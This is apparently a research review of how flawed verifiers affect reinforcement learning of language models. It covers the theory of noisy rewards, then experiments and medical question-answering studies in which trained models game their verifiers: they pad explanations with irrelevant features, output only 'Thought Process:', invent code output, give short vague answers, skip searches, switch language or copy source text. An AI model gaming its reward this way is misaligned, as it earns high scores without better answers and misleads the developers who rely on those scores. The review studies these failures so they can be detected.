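With a perfect verifier, $t=1$ and $f=0$, so the reward equals $p$. If $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, raising $p$ by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by only 8. The errors weaken the signal, but the expected reward still rises with $p$ as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. This is true only if the errors are *random*, meaning that their probability depends on nothing about a claim except whether it is supported.

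*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, gives the same equation. Statisticians call the slope $t-f$ Youden's index, or $J$, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact corresponds to a $J$ of 0.49, about half that of a perfect verifier. For the DeBERTa model that Kumar and colleagues tested on company filings, $J$ is about 0.05.

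Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how $J$ affects GRPO training when each answer is either right or wrong. The expected gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their analysis, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Accuracy doesn't improve if $J$ is zero, and it falls if $J$ is negative.

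They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the results of the tests at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps the results were:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
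| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted. However, the runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy rewards would have caught up.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses with an 8-billion-parameter model, also on Python problems. When they flipped the results for up to 20% of groups, the final reward stayed within one point of the reward from training without errors, though the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping all the answers in a group together is a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $1-2q$ times the correct one. At a rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.891, while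 flipping individual answers lowered it to 0.864.

The same researchers tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier did far more harm than 20% random noise, though these are single runs and the two verifiers differ in both the number and the pattern of their errors.

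More computation may not make up for noise in practice. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with 36 combinations of error rates and with 8, 16 or 32 answers per group. Larger groups raised accuracy but did not close the gap between good and bad verifiers. This doesn't refute the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts that final accuracy depends on $J$ when training uses a KL penalty, as it did in this experiment.

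Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, whereas Rad and colleagues found the opposite. The equation Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results gives little support to either view. For the larger model, it predicts that accepting 30% of wrong answers would raise accuracy about 8 points above the level reached with a perfect verifier, and that rejecting 27% of right answers would raise it by almost the same amount. Neither prediction is very plausible, and the experiment had only one run per setting.

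### Errors that a model can learn to make

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its wording. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the difference between systematic and random errors because only systematic errors have triggers that a model can learn to produce.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the verifier has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, and a policy writes careful answers with 80% of their claims supported. These answers receive an average reward of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. Suppose also that the verifier passes one type of unsupported claim 85% of the time, such as a real figure attached to the wrong year. An answer made entirely of such claims receives an average reward of 0.85. Training therefore favours it over the careful answer, if the policy produces such answers often enough for training to reinforce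 them.

| Answer | Claims supported | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with ordinary errors | 80% | 0.74 |
| Only claims of the exploitable type | 0% | 0.85 |
| 80% supported, the rest exploitable | 80% | 0.89 |
| Fully supported | 100% | 0.90 |

Training is most likely to get stuck at the policy in the third row, which keeps its supported claims and changes only its errors to the exploitable type. This policy gets almost the full reward. Replacing an ordinary error with a supported claim raises that claim's expected reward by 0.8, but replacing an exploitable error raises it by only 0.05, so the policy gains little from correcting its errors. If the verifier passed the exploitable type 95% of the time, these claims would have a higher expected reward than supported ones, and training would push the policy to replace its supported claims as well.

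Egashira and colleagues observed both outcomes when they trained models to add three to six decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, the models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy. When the verifier instead accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and accuracy stopped rising. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

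In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of otherwise normal working and reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When it was "python", the model wrote code and invented the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model produces the triggering behaviour before training and whether answers with that behaviour tend to be right. The verifier's initial error rate does not predict either of these factors.

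The near-miss result is relevant to finance, where even FinGround's specialised checks accept many near misses. Training against a verifier with this weakness would do less to teach a model to get the last digits right.

Models can also learn to exploit errors in a judge that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which an LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". They also cite a study of mathematical answers in which simple tricks worked up to 78% of the time against verifiers that write out their verdicts, while classifiers remained robust. This is mildly encouraging for entailment classifiers, but checking a mathematical answer against a known solution is a narrower task than judging factual support.

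### When every answer gets the same reward

A verifier can also fail by making no distinctions at all. If all the rewards in a GRPO group equal $c$, their mean $\bar r$ is also $c$, and the numerator of every advantage is

$$r_i - \bar r = c - c = 0$$

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if the shared reward is high. If a verifier passes 97% of answers independently of one another, all eight answers in a group will pass 78% of the time. *Signal collapse*, in which a verifier gives nearly every claim the same label, can therefore leave the model with nothing to learn from during most of a training run.

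When rewards are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation exaggerates the differences between them. Four answers with rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 have advantages of about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7. The difference of 0.01 may be an accident of wording, but it counts as much as a real difference in quality.

### What theory says about flawed rewards

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They proved that if the policy can vary freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because both expected rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities, so unless the two always rise together, some change of policy raises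 one and lowers the other.

A verifier with random errors passes this test because $f+(t-f)p$ always rises with $p$, but one with systematic errors generally fails it. The theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, not that training will produce it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage develops in a 2023 study of reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference. They let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward in reinforcement learning followed the curve

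$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models generally allowed more improvement before the decline. The practical difficulty is that a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where the peak is.

How much a KL penalty helps depends on its strength. For a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the earlier illustration, suppose that 1% of the starting answers consist of exploitable claims and the rest are careful answers. The rewards of 0.85 and 0.74 differ by 0.11, so the odds of an exploitable answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.11/\beta}$:

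| $\beta$ | Exploitable answers in the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% |

Mitsuhashi and colleagues used the last value, although its effect there is not quite the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a verifier with a negative $J$. The penalty prevents complete collapse, but the model still settles at a worse level than where it started.

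Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that the starting policy produces answers overrated by at least $M$ with probability $M^{-k}$, for some constant $k$. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the policy's probability to these answers adds about $\varepsilon M$ to the expected reward and at most $\varepsilon k\log M$ to the KL divergence. If $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{M}$, the reward gain is about $\sqrt{M}$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no change in its behaviour and hardly any improvement in its true quality.

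An entailment probability can't exceed 1, so this argument does not apply to it directly. For any reward between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of $D$ can change the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This limit is 0.1 when $D$ is 0.02, but it reaches 1 when $D$ is 2 and no longer restricts the change. The limit does not apply if a developer uses the verifier's raw log-odds as the reward, because log-odds are unbounded.

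### Training against an exact reward

The arithmetic and coding experiments can check only whether a final answer is right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also check the reasons given for an answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks requests from AI agents according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data include passwords. A language model reads the rules, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

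There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every *minimal sufficient reason* for a decision. Each is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. The true reward is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation cites. Explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision lose points.

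The researchers degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, while the program recorded the true reward. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. The table gives its final score, or two scores where they ran the training twice. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half.

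| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to decide which features are cited | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| 5% noise | Randomly changes which features count as cited | 0.080 | 0.821 |
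| 15% noise | As above | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | As above | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |

Reward hacking is clearest with the sufficiency verifier. In the first run, it gave the trained model 0.940 on the held-out cases, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features to its explanations. One late example cites eight features, of which only three matter. Because those three settle the decision, the verifier gives the explanation a perfect score, but its precision is 3/8 and its true reward is 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the change.

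The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. As a result, every answer in a group got the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps.

Two of the three noise levels left the model worse than it started. This does not necessarily contradict the theory of random errors, because the noise changes the list of cited features before the program calculates F1, and so does not shrink all differences in reward by the same factor. Noise of 15% per feature also affects about 80% of explanations. The optimiser also mattered. In earlier runs without a limit on the size of each update, the true reward fell to 0.083 under 15% noise, and to 0.401 in one run with the exact reward.

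### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error without training a model. For 60 requests, they wrote explanations with known faults, such as missing reasons, irrelevant ones or the wrong decision. They counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it overrated explanations on average (*optimistic*) or underrated them (*pessimistic*).

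If answers are only right or wrong, selection error equals one minus the AUC. The best single method in *TRUE* has an AUC of 81.5%, so its selection error is 18.5%, close to the sufficiency verifier's. The comparison is loose because *TRUE* ranks claims about different sources against each other, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

The audit predicted the effect of training against the LLM judge better than the researchers did. At the start of training, the judge gave the model's explanations a score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, so the researchers expected reward hacking. But the judge rarely ranked two explanations in the wrong order, and training against it did no measurable harm. Overrating every answer by the same amount is harmless because it leaves the advantages unchanged.

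Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers are more dangerous, doing 2.3 times as much damage for a given selection error. But the sufficiency verifier and 15% noise had similar selection errors and led to almost the same final true rewards. The factor of 2.3 comes from adjusting for skipped steps, since the sufficiency runs did the same damage with only 55% to 66% of the updates. The two differed more clearly in the scores the developer sees, which were low with the noisy verifier and nearly perfect with the sufficiency verifier.

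### What failed to replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several training configurations. The sufficiency verifier again did worse than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The models also cited more features each time. But the loss was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment.

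Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. They ruled out the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision as causes, and longer training did not increase the damage. The model's initial skill made some difference. When they gave the weaker model more preparation, its loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087. An 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on their hardware.

The repeated runs are better evidence that optimistic errors are worse. With matched settings, 15% noise lowered performance by only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs, compared with 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.122 for the recall-only one. A test on 14 real sets of access rules was inconclusive because the task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

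### How far this applies to entailment

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to establish a conclusion, and it does not penalize irrelevant additions. With an entailment verifier, a policy rewarded for its share of supported claims can similarly gain by adding well-supported statements that nobody asked for, or by copying sentences from the source.

However, the sufficiency verifier's flaw is in its formula, so anyone who reads the formula can predict padding, whereas a neural verifier's flaws come from its training data and may involve any kind of wording. The LLM judge was the only learned verifier in the experiment, and it caused no harm in its single run. The noise studies cover code and mathematics, not entailment, and use models of at most 9 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one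 from the Qwen family, and that there is still no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. These experiments show that training with a verifier that has a low error rate can make a model worse, but they don't indicate how much damage to expect from a particular entailment model.

The audit method is easier to transfer than the numerical results. A developer could take financial questions with known answers and write several responses to each: one fully supported, one with a near miss, one with a figure from the wrong year and one padded with irrelevant facts. The verifier's selection error is the share of pairs in which it scores the worse response higher. Agand's flip rate is similar but compares only a correct answer with an altered copy. Both tests cover only the faults their designers thought of, and a policy may develop others during training.

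## Training medical question-answering models against four verifiers

The most direct comparison of entailment verifiers as training rewards is a May 2026 study by Ji and colleagues, who trained the same language model four times to answer medical questions, each time with a different verifier in the reward. Because no program can compute the true reward for a medical answer, they compared the trained models on how closely their answers resembled reference answers and on how many of their claims a verifier accepted.

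### The agent and its reward

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It worked as an agent that could search, submit a draft to the verifier for checking, or give its final answer. The searches covered research abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles. If the model gave its final answer with checks remaining, the system ran one automatically.

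The 1,513 training questions came from three datasets, which include questions that members of the public asked doctors on Reddit and questions about research abstracts. The main test used 1,479 questions: 674 about medicines, 618 yes-or-no questions about biomedical literature, 100 general health questions, and 87 from the same sources as the training data. Ji and colleagues call all four sets held-out, although the last contains familiar kinds of question. Their headline scores weight the four sets equally, so these 87 questions together count as much as the 674 about medicines.

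The reward for an answer is

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the verifier's confidence in its verdict on claim $k$, and $s_k$ is the score for that verdict (+1 for entailed, 0 for neutral, −1.5 for contradicted). The base reward $r_{\text{base}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to measure correctness. $P$ is a penalty of 0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags, or 0.3 if it has fewer than 50 characters. Full support doubles the base reward. Ji and colleagues multiply the two terms instead of adding them so that a model can't make up for a wrong answer with well-supported claims.

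The formula doesn't fully achieve this, because part of the base reward doesn't depend on correctness. Exact agreement with the reference answer makes up 58% of it, word overlap 25%, and length 17%. The reference answers in the tests are more than 500 characters long, so exact agreement is probably very rare, and word overlap is typically about 0.2. The length reward reaches its maximum at 80 characters, so a typical answer at least that long has a base reward of about 0.22, more than three quarters of it from length.

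An answer that shares no words with the reference still gets a base reward of 0.17. If the verifier rates every claim in it as supported with full confidence, the total is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for a typical answer whose claims are all neutral. A model could therefore earn the higher reward by answering a question about a drug's side effects with well-supported claims about what doctors prescribe it for. Beyond 80 characters, or about a dozen words, only the word overlap rewards a longer answer.

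### Four verifiers

The verifiers differ in how they split an answer into claims and in how they reach a verdict:

| Verifier | Splits the answer | Gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | By sentence | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, from the probabilities of the label words |
| Medical classifier | By sentence | PubMedBERT, a 110-million-parameter model with a classification head |
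| Hybrid | With GPT-4o-mini | Meditron-3-8B, as above |
| GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, in the same call |

The classifier was trained on 11,232 examples from MedNLI, a dataset that pairs sentences from hospital discharge summaries with hypotheses written by physicians. It labelled 84.1% of the MedNLI test examples correctly.

### Signal collapse

During training, the log-probability verifier labelled between 97% and 99% of claims neutral. With nearly every $s_k$ at zero, $\phi$ is close to zero and the reward reduces to $r_{\text{base}} + P$. The model could still learn from the rest of the formula, because answers to the same question differed in length and word overlap, so their rewards were not all equal. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a gradient of zero, which is true only of the verifier's contribution.

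To find the cause, they changed the verifier one step at a time and recorded the share of claims that it labelled as entailed:

| Verifier | Claims entailed |
|---|---|
| Log-probability, evidence cut at 256 tokens | 0% |
| The same, evidence cut at 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| The same, with GPT-4o-mini splitting the claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also giving the verdicts | 65.6% to 77.5% |
| Medical classifier, without these changes | 54.0% |

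They conclude that there were three causes: truncated evidence, sentences that contain several claims, and a bias of log-probability scoring towards the neutral label. The first is well supported, because lengthening the evidence ended the total collapse. Multi-part claims seem to have mattered little here, since splitting the claims differently added less than two percentage points. Replacing the scorer had a large effect, which is consistent with a bias. However, the prompt for GPT-4o-mini discouraged neutral verdicts, which could have raised the figure without improving judgement.

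The hybrid verifier complicates this account. It combines claims from GPT-4o-mini with log-probability scoring, the same combination described in the third row of the table, but the support rate is 37.5% in that row and 75.8% for the hybrid in the main results. Ji and colleagues cite the higher figure as evidence that a new scorer removes the bias, although the hybrid uses the old scorer.

The classifier did not collapse on the same pairs of claims and evidence, so the failure does not affect every small verifier that runs locally. But this shows only that its verdicts varied, which would also be true of a verifier that chose labels at random. Nobody compared the classifier's verdicts during this training with human labels. The classifier had itself been trained on pairs from hospital notes, whereas the evidence here came from research abstracts and textbooks.

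Ji and colleagues argue that accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted the collapse, because Meditron-3-8B is 81.2% accurate. The same team obtained that figure a few months earlier in *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), where they fine-tuned the model on labels from GPT-4.1 and measured how often it agreed with GPT-4.1 on new claims. Its F1 score was 92.9 for neutral claims, 46.3 for entailed ones and 23.4 for contradicted ones. The high accuracy thus came mostly from the neutral label, and it was measured on a fine-tuned model, not on the log-probability scorer used in the reward. Separate scores for each label would have given some warning, but it is better to check the mix of labels a verifier gives to the policy's own answers, as Ji and colleagues recommend.

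### Shortcuts under the GPT-4o-mini verifier

The GPT-4o-mini verifier gave varied verdicts, but the model found ways to earn reward without giving better answers. Each time, the researchers changed the reward or the setup to block the latest shortcut:

| Setup | What the model did | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini verifier alone | Shortened its answers from 394 characters to 130 on average | Penalty for missing tags and very short answers |
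| With the penalty | Wrote 216 characters, but did not search at all for 98% of questions | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| With the search bonus | Searched for 96.6% of questions, but cut its answers to 141 characters | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the estimated difficulty of the question |
| With the limits | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese | Instruction to answer in English |

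Ji and colleagues say the answers became short because a shorter answer has fewer claims that the verifier can mark as contradicted. Because $\phi$ is an average, dropping claims at random would not raise the expected reward. Keeping only the safest claim would raise it, which is also why the one-sentence answer about the food company earned the most. One shortened answer, to a question about whether eating flakes of skin from psoriasis could cause prion disease, says that this may not lead to the disease but advises against it. That answer is hard to contradict but gives the patient almost no information.

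When the model answers without searching, the verifier presumably has no evidence to contradict the answer. The researchers suggest that Chinese answers escaped contradiction because the verifier was set up for English, and that they earned about as much for word overlap as English answers. The claim about word overlap is doubtful, since a Chinese answer shares few words with an English reference. But word overlap contributes only about 0.05 to a typical base reward, so losing it would reduce the reward very little.

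It is less certain that each countermeasure caused the next shortcut. In a run with no countermeasures, the verifier's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers became short at about step 60, searching declined at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. The shortcuts emerged in the same order even though nothing blocked the earlier ones. This run was longer than the others, at 377 steps against a typical 150 to 200, but all three shortcuts had appeared by the time most of the other runs ended.

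In the same plots, the model trained against the medical classifier kept its answer length and search rate steady. But on a further set of 85 questions, which the researchers left out of the main results, it made no searches, while the models trained against the other three verifiers had at least some evidence to check. Ji and colleagues treat the resulting support rate of 0% as a measurement artefact. The rate is indeed not a valid measure of support, but not searching is also the second shortcut in the table.

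*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways models have exploited medical verifiers. One verifier favoured vague diagnoses because they match many diseases, and some models added rare diseases to every case to earn points.

### Whether a moderate signal beats a strong one

Ji and colleagues conclude from these runs that verifiers that accept a moderate share of claims train better models than verifiers that accept most claims. They measure quality mainly with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words in an answer with those in the reference. An answer that closely resembles the reference could therefore score well even if it gave one wrong dose. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.538 before training, 0.600 after training against the classifier, and 0.591 after training against GPT-4o-mini.

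The difference of 0.009 is between single runs, and the researchers accept that it could be noise. They still consider the ranking of the two robust, but several of their other results are evidence against this.

The model trained against the collapsed verifier scored 0.599, so a verifier that contributed almost nothing did as well as the moderate one. The same verifier also did well on two other base models:

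| Verifier used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.599 | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| Medical classifier | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.542 or 0.555 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.582 or 0.565 | 0.437 |

Where the table gives two scores, the paper reports them in different places. The log-probability verifier scores best, or within 0.001 of the best, in every column. It beats the classifier by 0.076 on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger difference than the one used to support the claim about moderate signals. GPT-4o-mini did worst on Llama-3.1-8B, partly because half of that model's outputs lacked valid answer tags.

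Ji and colleagues attribute the collapsed verifier's good result to the automatic check, which taught the model to keep to the required format. They also ran a control that kept the check but gave the verifier's verdicts no weight, and that model scored 0.576. The two setups are nearly equivalent, since the verdicts hardly affect the reward in either, yet their scores differ by 0.023. If similar runs can vary that much, a difference of 0.009 means very little.

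The ranking also depends on how heavily the reward weights the verifier. The formula above has an implicit weight of 1 on $\phi$, and the researchers tried two others:

| Weight on the verifier | Medical classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

The classifier leads only at a weight of 1. The researchers had predicted that increasing the weight would hardly change the classifier's results and would steadily worsen GPT-4o-mini's, but neither happened. With all the countermeasures in place, the GPT-4o-mini version reached 0.601, level with the classifier. This suggests that any harm came from shortcuts the researchers could block, not from the strength of the signal itself.

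The labels "moderate" and "strong" are also hard to interpret. They rest on support rates of 54.0% for the model trained against the classifier and 86.1% for the one trained against GPT-4o-mini, but the paper is inconsistent about which verifier judged the models. Its discussion of limitations attributes all support rates to GPT-4o-mini, while the notes to its results imply that most verifiers assessed the models trained against them. If GPT-4o-mini judged every model, then training against the classifier produced less support than training against the collapsed verifier, whose model had a rate of 80.1%. If each verifier judged its own model, then the gap between 54.0% and 86.1% may reflect the strictness of the two judges more than the quality of the two models. Another table lists a support rate of 80.1% for the classifier's model, with the same BERTScore and tag rate as the collapsed run,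 which looks like a copying error.

An evaluation by GPT-4o-mini would not be conclusive anyway, because that model also supplied one of the rewards. In *MedRAGChecker*, even the stronger judges GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the same label to only 32.1% of claims about the Reddit questions, little better than chance.

On Qwen3-4B, the classifier's support rate was 85.3%, about as high as GPT-4o-mini's on the larger model, but every output followed the format and word overlap did not fall. Ji and colleagues infer that the strength of a signal depends on both the policy and the verifier, and that a smaller model may find fewer shortcuts. A simpler reading is that the support rate doesn't predict whether shortcuts will appear. The results for this model also omit answer length, so the first shortcut could have gone undetected.

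The collapse and the shortcuts are much better supported than the ranking. Random variation between runs does not explain a verifier that labels 97% of claims neutral, and the same 0% support rate appeared with Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in length, searching and language are also too large to be noise, although they come from one base model and one set of countermeasures. The study does not establish that any of the four verifiers improved the answers, and no physician rated them. The model that got the least signal from its verifier did about as well on BERTScore as the best of the others. Its word overlap with the reference answers was a little lower than that of the model trained against the classifier (0.197 against 0.215), but it was higher on Llama-3.1-8B (0.210 against 0.163).

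### Whether EvidenceRL could have detected the same shortcuts

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) reports clearer gains with a similar verifier, a PubMedBERT model trained on general and clinical NLI pairs. The researchers trained models to read an intensive-care patient's record and name five likely heart conditions, each with a paragraph of reasoning. They used 3,700 patients for training and 1,000 for testing.

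The verifier compares each paragraph of reasoning with several premises. Each premise combines the patient's main complaint and recent history with one other part of the record, such as an imaging report. The score for a premise is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the system keeps the score furthest from zero. A strong contradiction can therefore override weaker support, which couldn't happen if the system kept only the highest entailment score. The reward is a weighted sum of the score kept, with a weight of 2, and separate scores for correct diagnoses and valid format, each with a weight of 1.

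For Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score of the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. These were the largest gains among the five models trained. For Gemma-3-12B, F1 rose from 46.5 to 49.3 and the share from 31.0% to 38.0%.

When Tamo and colleagues rewarded only correctness and format, Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 57.5. Adding the verifier lowered this by three points and lowered the scores of two Gemma models by about three and five points, so the verifier does not explain the better diagnoses. It did raise the entailment score, but that is the quantity it rewarded, and the main evaluation measured it with the same verifier.

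Tamo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different NLI model, and all the changes went in the same direction but were smaller. The share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 percentage points according to the training verifier and by 1 to 16 according to the second model. The share of diagnoses that were both wrong and contradicted by the record fell by up to 13 points according to the training verifier and by up to 1.8 according to the second model. They attribute the difference to the second model's lack of medical training. Some of it could equally have arisen because the policies learned what the training verifier accepts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

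The design of the task ruled out some of the shortcuts that Ji and colleagues saw, but the evaluation could have missed others:

| Shortcut | Was it possible? | Would the reported results reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | In part: the model had to give five diagnoses, but the reasoning could shrink | No, they include no answer lengths |
| Not searching | No, the prompt contained the evidence | Not applicable |
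| Switching language | Yes | Probably, through fewer correct diagnoses |
| Vague diagnoses | Yes | Only if the LLM judge rejected them |
| Restating the record | Yes | No |

The last of these gaps is the most serious. The verifier scores the reasoning against premises that include the patient's record, so a paragraph that accurately restates the record can score well even if it doesn't support the diagnosis. The prompt also told the models to cite exact values from the record. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that a verifier rarely marks copied sentences as unsupported, and a second NLI model would probably have the same weakness.

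One worked example suggests that vague diagnoses can score higher than specific ones. The patient had suffered an acute heart attack. A model trained only on example answers ranked a specific type of heart attack first and cited a raised level of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. The verifier scored its reasoning at −0.35. The EvidenceRL model cited the same troponin level but named "myocardial ischemia", a broader term for poor blood supply to the heart, and its reasoning scored 0.93. This is only one patient, and the published reasoning is abridged.

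Tamo and colleagues checked whether the policies had learned to exploit the correctness reward, which accepts a diagnosis if a language model places it close enough in meaning to a true one. Apparently they had not, since an LLM judge agreed with 98.0% of these acceptances after training, compared with 97.2% for untrained models. Tamo and colleagues do not report checking the entailment reward against human judgement.

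Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) evaluated a later medical system more fully in *MedAgent-R1*. They trained a search agent with an entailment reward that penalises any answer given without retrieving evidence. They ran the training three times, graded the results with language models not used in training, and had physicians check the grading. When they replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the entailment reward but by only 5 for one rewarded for correct answers alone, which evidently relied much less on what it had retrieved.

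## Copying as a way to earn an entailment reward

A good verifier accepts almost any sentence copied from the evidence, because every statement entails itself. A policy can therefore increase its reward by copying more. Researchers knew of this risk in early work on entailment rewards for summaries, but copying was not the main problem there.

### An early success with summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained language models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. In their dataset, each article's opening sentence is the reference summary and the rest is the source. Only about 20% of these references follow from the source, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

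The researchers started with a model trained by imitation and continued with reinforcement learning. The verifier was the 11-billion-parameter NLI model from *TRUE*, with the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis. For an article $x$ and summary $y$, the reward was

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment}\mid x,y) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The second term is a KL penalty, since its average over the policy's summaries is minus the KL divergence. The researchers tried two values of $\alpha$, and three people rated each of 100 summaries per model:

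| Model | Accepted by the verifier | Supported, according to people | Captures the main idea, according to people | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

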